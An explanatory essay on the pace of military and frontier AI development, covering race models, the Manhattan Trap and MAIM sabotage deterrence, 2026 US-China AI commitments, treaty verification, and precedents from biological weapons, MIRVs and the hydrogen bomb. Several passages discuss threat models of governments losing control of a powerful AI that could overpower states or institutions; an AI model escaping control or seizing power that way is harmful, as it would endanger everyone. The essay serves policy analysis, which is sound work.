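| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Racing raises a state's score by 1 whatever its rival does. The state gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

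Suppose each state also faces an expected loss from its own haste, equal to the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the harm it would do. If that loss is more than 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does. With a 10 percent chance of a failure whose harm is 8, the expected loss is 0.8, so both states still race. At 15 percent the loss is 1.2, and both hold back without a treaty. The dispute about pace is therefore partly about the size of this loss. Hegseth thinks it is smaller than the gain from speed, and Scharre worries that it is larger.

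A selfish government counts only the losses it expects to bear itself, so the risk of a failure that would mostly hurt its rival or bystanders doesn't slow it down. The payoffs also change in a war. Russia and Ukraine lose soldiers while they wait for a better drone, so the payoff from holding back is much lower than 3 for either of them.

A rogue state is a third player that signs no agreement and may copy a weapon from either of the other two. Suppose haste lowers each racing state's payoff by 0.5, and once either state has raced, a rogue state copies the weapon, which lowers both states' payoffs by 1. A state that races alone then gets 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if its rival is racing, the rogue state will copy the weapon anyway. The state then races too, because racing gives it −0.5 and holding back gives it −1.

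In this version each state wants to do whatever the other does, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither state gains by cheating as long as it is confident that the other is holding back. But if the rogue state would have invented the weapon without copying it, both states lose 1 in every case and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So the risk of copying is a good reason for great powers to hold back together, but a much weaker reason for one of them to hold back alone.

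### More racers and closer races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The race is to build the first extremely powerful AI, so it concerns frontier models rather than drones.

Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

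Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Doing so is worthwhile if

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

or, more simply, if s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. If it leads a bitter enemy by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, it can afford a safety level of 0.5.

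Both sides of the dispute about pace can use this result. A longer lead makes the winner safer, which supports Anthropic's plan to hold China back with chip controls. Less enmity has the same effect, which supports talking to China, and chip controls might well increase enmity.

More racers usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. Information about skill also makes it more dangerous. These are the average chances of disaster when skill varies evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum:

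| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary settings, so only the direction matters. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it has to give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own.

The dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead. The teams choose their safety levels at the same time and never learn how careful the others are, so the model doesn't cover an inspector who could tell them. The result therefore doesn't show that inspections are harmful.

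The model also assumes that the race ends with one winner. That might be true of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but it is not true of attack drones, because a country that fields a better drone this year may be behind again next year.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that could match people at most tasks. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied the same year in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race.

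People who want such a race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions:

- A rival that sees a decisive advantage coming has a strong reason to attack before it arrives.
- An AI that could defeat a great power could also do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
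- Whoever controls such an AI could overpower the institutions of their own country as well as foreign enemies.

Some researchers conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is possible and in each state's interest.

A supporter of racing can avoid the trap by dropping the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. But then coming second is no longer a catastrophe, and there is much less reason to race. The argument is weakest for an advantage that is large enough to be worth having but too small to start a war over. Most AI-enabled weapons are probably in that range, so the trap is an argument against racing to superintelligence and has little bearing on how quickly an army should field drones.

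Some people want to win the race so that they can be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead without starting a preventive war. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead for safety work, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

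### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal is to make racing pointless by threatening to wreck the winner's work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

The reasoning is that rivals have good reason to stop a state from seeking dominance through AI. The state could dictate terms to everyone else if it succeeded, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control of its AI. Rivals could begin by covertly sabotaging the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. On this reasoning, a state that expects such a response will not make the attempt.

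Hendrycks and colleagues believe great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to state clearly which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres.

MAIM would limit only the most ambitious frontier projects. Its inventors consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential and want armies to adopt them. For terrorists and "small pariah states", they recommend tracking AI chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into the models rather than relying on sabotage.

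The main objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be believable when it is needed. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless, and they say cyberattacks might not be enough to stop it. They think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But then the threat would become believable only in the middle of an extremely dangerous crisis.

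MAIM also gives governments conflicting incentives. It works best if they are open about their data centres, but a government that fears an attack has strong reason to hide them, bury them or spread them out.

### Is China racing?

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could provoke a race that China hasn't yet joined. They see three dangers in such a race:

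- The United States might lose it. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees which.
- It might cause a war. Governments would have less time to decide in a crisis, and since nobody can measure AI capabilities well, both sides might expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend.
- Either country might lose control of its AI, because a race takes time and money away from safety research.

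They consider the third danger the worst, since it could threaten human survival.

The paper's case that China isn't racing to superintelligence rests on public evidence. Neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not obviously talk or act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story that China is racing was created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States, many in the technology industry.

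Chinese companies' habit of publishing the weights of their best models fits this account, because a country seeking a monopoly on powerful AI would be unlikely to give it away. But a secret programme wouldn't be visible, and companies can behave differently from the government. It is also hard to distinguish a country that has chosen not to race from one that can't. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If a lack of chips is what keeps China from racing, it may start once it has enough.

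The evidence is very different for weapons. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military and state arms companies had awarded in 2020, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed large uncrewed submarines and jet drones meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, though a parade doesn't prove that the weapons work. The contracts show that China was buying military AI well before Hegseth's memorandum.

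In 2018 China told the United Nations that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which hardly any army would want.

American restraint would probably not persuade China to field fewer AI-enabled weapons, but it might help keep China out of a race to superintelligence, if China isn't in one already. People who argue about whether "China will slow down" often consider only weapons or only superintelligence.

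### Why Scharre rejects the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre has warned for years against rushing, but he argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. He says AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. The competition also fails the usual test for an arms race, which is how quickly rivals' military budgets grow. Scharre takes his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by as much as 25. One estimate put American military spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

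Those figures are old, but faster growth in AI spending doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. The world's military AI spending doubled in 2023, but the increase was roughly $4.6 billion, or 0.2 percent of total military spending of about $2.4 trillion. AI spending can double every year for some time before it has much effect on total defence budgets.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better description, but not a reassuring one, because competition for speed could leave commanders on all sides with less control than any of them wanted. He compares this to poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without much advantage for either.

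Governments can end a spending race by agreeing to buy less, but a cap on spending would do little about automation, because an army can hand more decisions to software without buying more weapons. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that it can be rational for a state to arm even when it knows its rivals will respond.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

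The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, the presidents discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

At the second, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments committed in writing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which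 could help keep disputes from escalating.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unclear whether they agree on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

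The channel took time to set up. On 10 or 11 November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In China's account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but his appeal was general and didn't mention weapons.

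| Commitment | In writing? | Main thing left open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes, by both governments | What it should achieve |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, by both governments | What counts as an incident |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both militaries have agreed in writing to conclude one | Its contents |
| Human involvement in major military operations | No, only in Bessent's account | What "major" and "involved" mean |

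Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge to keep humans involved would work. Taken literally, it would allow almost everything armies do now. A commander who orders an offensive is involved in launching it, even if thousands of autonomous drones then choose their own targets. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was stronger because it covered one specific decision and both governments confirmed it in writing.

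None of these commitments would slow anything down. A warning channel can help stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either country builds or fields. Bessent told CNBC that the pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

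The American government is also more reluctant than China's to accept international rules. After the September summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Euronews described the position in November with the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

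Xi's appeals make it harder to claim that China has already refused limits. They don't prove that China would accept them, since a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, just as the leader has an interest in keeping everyone where they are. The United States could test Xi's sincerity by proposing a specific limit with inspections.

### How good would inspections have to be?

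An agreement can survive imperfect inspections if each side expects to catch the other reasonably soon. Suppose the game at the beginning of this section lasts ten years, and haste costs nothing. Two states that both hold back get 3 a year, or 30 each. If one of them secretly races for T years before its rival finds out, and then both race, the cheater gets

4T + (10 − T)

This is more than 30 only if T is greater than about 6.7 years, so a state that expects its rival to catch it within six years is better off keeping its word. But a state can hide a violation for longer than that, as the Soviet Union did with its illegal biological weapons programme.

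The calculation also assumes that the rival can still respond when it discovers the cheating. This is reasonable for drones, since the rival can start building its own, but it may be wrong for superintelligence if the first country to build it can prevent anyone else from catching up. An agreement on superintelligence would therefore need much faster detection than one on drones.

### What inspectors can and can't count

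Targeting software is harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because an army can copy a program to ten thousand drones in an afternoon. An update can also let a drone that waits for a pilot's decision act without one, with no change that a satellite or an inspector could see.

Random inspections are better at catching forbidden hardware than forbidden software. Suppose a treaty forbids a certain part, and a state secretly fits it to 5 percent of its 10,000 drones. An inspector who opens 50 drones at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the treaty forbids a program instead, the state can delete it before the inspector arrives and reinstall it afterwards, so opening more drones won't help.

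Inspectors could tell whether a drone is still running approved software by checking the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But even harmless repairs change the fingerprint. Someone also has to find out what the approved software does, and letting a rival study it would show the rival how to fool it. The two states could ask a neutral laboratory to test it instead, if they could find one they both trusted.

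Some things are easier to verify because they are physical:

- **Data centres.** The largest ones need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can see, so a government could estimate how much computing power a rival has. It couldn't tell from outside what the computers are doing.
- **Advanced chips.** Few factories can make them, which makes the supply easier to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to have built-in features that report where they are.
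- **Airframes and launchers.** Inspectors can count them, and a limit on numbers would reduce the danger of saturation whatever software the drones run.
- **Control links.** The drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. A treaty could require such equipment, although an antenna doesn't prove that anyone is using it.
- **Large tests.** It would be difficult to practise with a swarm of a thousand drones in the open without a satellite noticing. A state could still do much of the work in simulation.

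An inspector who can't tell whether software obeys the rules can still check for some of the things needed to break them on a large scale. For frontier models, the most useful thing to check is access to many advanced chips.

That method will become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 advanced chips to train today, and the number falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it would take about 1,200, which would fit in an ordinary office building. If their agreement relied on counting chips, the two governments would have to lower its limits every year and inspect more and more buildings, or use those four years to find something better to verify.

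## What earlier weapons decisions show

American presidents have weighed speed against restraint with earlier weapons. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but went ahead with missiles that carry several warheads. Two decades earlier, Harry Truman had ordered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of his government's scientists. In all three cases, slowing down would have meant holding back the weapon itself, whether in research, stockpiling or deployment.

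### Biological weapons

In the summer of 1963 the biologist Matthew Meselson took a temporary job at the US arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking why the centre had a 10,000-gallon tank for growing anthrax. The colonel showing him around said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

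Meselson objected to biological weapons precisely because they were cheap. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford, so a cheap substitute would add little to its power while greatly strengthening everyone else. He says it was in America's interest "to keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". This is the simplest form of the copying argument. Meselson spent years writing papers on the subject, and it helped that he often had lunch with Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

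On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He limited research to defence and backed a British proposal for a treaty. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

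The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with the military's own institutes, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, defected in 1992. He wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme better.

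In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years Meselson found this plausible. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson's team then traced the deaths to the plant.

People who want to move fast can cite all this as proof that a rival won't copy your restraint. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* similarly argues that arms control fails against a ruler like Saddam Hussein, who may refuse to sign an agreement or lie about complying. Iraq signed the convention in 1972, yet by 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

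People who favour restraint can reply that Soviet cheating did little harm to the United States, which could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Biological weapons also haven't spread as far as Meselson feared. No state is known to have used them on a large scale since the Second World War, although the US government believes that Russia and North Korea have programmes today. Armed groups that tried to use them have mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came, according to the FBI, from a scientist at Fort Detrick who worked on defences against such weapons.

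It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Nixon. When Statecraft asked whether more countries would have such weapons without the convention, Meselson called the question very difficult. He thinks the main obstacle is deciding to have them, because simple ones aren't hard to make. If he is right, an American programme might have tempted other governments by suggesting the weapons were worth having. But Aum's failure suggests they are harder to make than he thinks, in which case they might have stayed rare anyway.

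Accounts also differ on how much Nixon gave up. Meselson says that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting the armed services in any biological weapon, because planners need to know how many aircraft to send, and for most diseases nobody knew the dose that infects a person. Tularemia, or rabbit fever, was an exception because the army had tested it on volunteers. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, concludes that Nixon ended it just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Both accounts could be true, because generals may not want a weapon even if it works in trials.

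Nixon may also have cared less about cheap weapons than Meselson did. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one point in his memo on toxins had mattered to the president, which was that Nixon's credibility would suffer if he renounced nerve gas but kept botulinum toxin.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s, American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), make striking first much more attractive.

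Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in hardened silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, so 4 percent of the silos it attacks survive.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the defender has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, at 500 silos | 0 | 520 |
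| 3 | 667, at all 1,000 silos | 333 | 40 |
| 10 | 200, at all 1,000 silos | 800 | 40 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. With three, it destroys nearly all of the enemy's missiles and keeps a third of its own. The two countries start with equal forces in every row, so equality alone doesn't make them safe.

The United States fielded its first MIRVs in 1970, on the Minuteman III missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) quotes the reasons Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later gave. He said the Soviet Union was building up its forces while Congress was hostile to defence spending, and MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads without adding missiles. More warheads would survive a Soviet attack, and they could overwhelm the missile defences Moscow was building. These were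 serious reasons, as the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year.

*The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) collects American and Russian accounts of what followed. The Soviet government approved a large missile with MIRVs in 1969 and began deploying it in 1975, five years after the United States first deployed Minuteman III. Soviet rockets were much bigger than American ones, so the Soviet Union was better placed to exploit the technology the United States had introduced. Minuteman III carried three warheads, while the Soviet missile carried eight and later ten.

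American land-based missiles became vulnerable as Soviet warheads grew more accurate. The air force wanted a new missile, the MX, but politicians argued for years about where to put it so it would survive an attack. It went into fixed silos in 1986. American submarines remained very hard to find, so the country could still retaliate. In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles, but the treaty never came into force.

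Kissinger had been central to the decision. In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", as Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) recounts. Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

But Kissinger understood the danger at the time. In July 1970 he wrote to Nixon that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, in the Los Angeles Times, points out that the Senate had also told him what a world with such missiles would be like.

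In his own defence, Kissinger wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983) that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme available to counter the Soviet build-up. He had also doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and he said Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. But according to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, the Americans linked a ban to inspections on Soviet soil because they knew Moscow would refuse.

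Michael Krepon, who wrote both Arms Control Wonk articles, argues that those inspections were unnecessary. Engineers had to test MIRVs in flight, and the United States could have monitored a ban on such tests from outside the Soviet Union. An official advisory panel told the Nixon administration that this was possible. The best time for a ban was before the Soviet Union started testing, but that was also when the United States had the largest lead to give up.

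Historians still disagree about whether restraint on MIRVs would have been better. In the collection that Krepon co-edited, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that American leaders had strategic reasons to go ahead, because they feared that holding back would embolden Moscow and make allies doubt American protection. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin think that early limits would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, agreed that the failure to ban MIRVs had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and sharp limits on missile defence, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

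There is good evidence that officials could foresee the result, and much weaker evidence that they could have prevented it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists wanted to respond by building the "super", or hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme.

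The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, though its members gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected that its power had no limit except what an aircraft or ship could carry, and that using it would slaughter a vast number of civilians. In reply to the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, six of them wrote that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". They added that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

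Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against the bomb. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect a test.

The scientists wanted to hold back one weapon, not to disarm. The same report called for more atomic bombs, better ways of using them on the battlefield, and research on "boosting" them with a little fusion fuel.

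Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, such as the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviet Union would eventually build one. They believed that if the United States held back, it would become a second-class power at best. Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950 and ordered an all-out effort in March. Between the two decisions, Americans learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, was a Soviet spy. According to an article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the case definitely influenced the March order. The article also says that Hans Bethe, a leading bomb physicist, rejected the popular story that Fuchs had given Moscow useful secrets about the hydrogen bomb.

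The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He worked out two alternative histories:

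| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet Union still tests a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, which alarms Washington into starting a crash programme. The programme moves quickly because computers have improved and research on boosting has continued. The alternatives differ in how much the Soviet Union learned from Mike. York thought Mike had shown Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and that its fallout might have given them clues. Without Mike, they would probably have needed some years longer.

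Even the worst case didn't worry York much, because the United States could have relied on its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, adds that the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200. He finds York's argument broadly convincing. Its weak point, he notes, is that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial design in 1951, during the crash programme, and nobody knows when they would have found it without one.

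Truman also didn't know what York knew in 1975. He had just seen the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner than most officials expected, and he could not be sure the next one would take six years.

An essay in the New York Review of Books argues that the United States and the Soviet Union may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, since neither government ever raised the question of joint restraint with the other. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. His account makes a joint pledge look unlikely, but it doesn't weaken York's estimate, which assumes no Soviet restraint.

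### How AI-enabled weapons compare

Here are the three weapons as they stood when presidents made their decisions, alongside the small AI-guided drones of today:

| | Cost of copying | Civilian demand | Visibility to inspectors | Usefulness to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low | High for the biology, none for the weapon | Poor | Doubtful |
| Missiles with MIRVs | High | Very low | Good during flight tests | High at first |
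| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | None | Good once there is a test | Limited, given the atomic bombs it already had |
| AI-guided drones | Low | High for the parts and much of the software | Poor | High |

Biological weapons are the closest match on everything except usefulness.

Meselson's point about cost applies well to AI-powered weapons, and AI researchers have used it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that a superpower has more to lose than to gain from an arms race in weapons that anyone can afford. The institute's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons compared its signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on weapons made from their own science. The institute gave Meselson an award in 2019. When Statecraft asked him what his work on chemical and biological weapons could teach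 us about AI, he said only that his advice had been "don't have it in the first place".

That advice comes too late for cheap attack drones, but it applies better to capabilities nobody has yet, such as an AI model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Unlike the older weapons, such a model might be very expensive to develop and almost free to copy.

York's point about the Mike test also applies to AI weapons. A rival that sees a new swarm or hacking model succeed learns that the idea works, even if it steals nothing. A government may therefore delay its rivals more by keeping a successful test secret than by fielding the weapon later.

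Civilian demand makes restraint less effective with AI than it could have been with the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee could say that the bomb had no known or foreseen use outside war, so if governments stopped working on it, nobody else would continue. Companies will go on improving cameras, chips and image recognition whatever armies decide, and rogue states can buy the results. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by allowing work on microbes for peaceful purposes but not for weapons, so vaccine makers lose nothing. Governments could treat AI the same way, by letting companies sell recognition software while forbidding weapons that use it to choose people as targets.

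Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a nuclear test, and a ban on testing MIRVs could have relied on watching missiles in flight, but developers can do much of their testing of target-selection software in simulation. Biological weapons are again the better precedent, and a discouraging one. Dozens of people died in Sverdlovsk, and outsiders still took more than ten years to establish why. A treaty without inspectors might still do some good. A former Soviet negotiator told Meselson that it gives one official in the room a reason to ask what will happen if other countries find out, although that evidently wasn't enough in the Soviet case.

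The comparison with biological weapons fails because AI-powered weapons are more useful to the military. Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted, and he kept a nuclear arsenal that could do the same job. Oppenheimer's committee also had a substitute in mind. Ukraine has no substitute for its drones, and an American commander in the Pacific might not have one either. The 1969 decision shows only that a country can safely give up a weapon it barely needs.

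MIRVs are the better precedent for a weapon that armed forces badly want. They gave the United States an advantage for about five years, but then the Soviet Union got more out of them because it had bigger rockets. Something similar could happen with drone swarms if the United States perfects the software and China obtains it, because China can put it on far more drones. The comparison isn't exact, because MIRVs mainly helped whoever struck first, while Ukraine uses drones largely to stop an invasion. But the precedent is still another reason for the United States to have defences ready before it fields such a swarm.

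## Which safeguards would make a slower pace protective

A slower pace protects nobody unless people use the extra time. They can spend it testing weapons, securing models or negotiating rules, and each safeguard holds back different actors:

| Safeguard | What it limits | Effect on a rival great power | Effect on a rogue state | Effect on an armed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on fielding | A country's own weapons | None directly | None directly | None directly |
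| Export controls on chips | Training of frontier models | Considerable | Considerable, unless a sponsor helps | Little, since few could afford to train one |
| Security for model weights | Theft of frontier models | Uncertain | Good | Good |
| Developers' weapons safeguards | Use of models that companies host | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Company limits on military use | The company's own customers | None | None | None |
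| International rules | Fielding and exports | Only if it agrees | Mostly through its suppliers | Mostly through its suppliers |

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on fielding these weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them twice, before formal development and again before fielding, though people often take it for a ban.

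At the second review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must be satisfied that the weapon works in realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Lawyers review it separately.

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. A commander who knows what a drone swarm will attack and limits it to one valley for twenty minutes could meet the standard without any contact with it after launch. Commanders can therefore follow the rule even when communications are jammed, but this flexibility also makes it hard to say when they have broken it.

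The directive exempts many AI-enabled weapons from senior review. A drone doesn't need the review if its pilot picks the tank and its software only follows that tank for the last few seconds. Neither does a supervised system that defends a base or a ship against a massed attack, as long as it doesn't target people. So some defences can already move through approval faster than other autonomous weapons.

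The directive also requires protection against tampering, which makes weapons harder to copy. Ukraine could read the code in the Russian drones that came down in Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted. A drone that erases its software when someone opens it would reveal much less, but adding that feature takes time, and an army in a hurry may leave it out.

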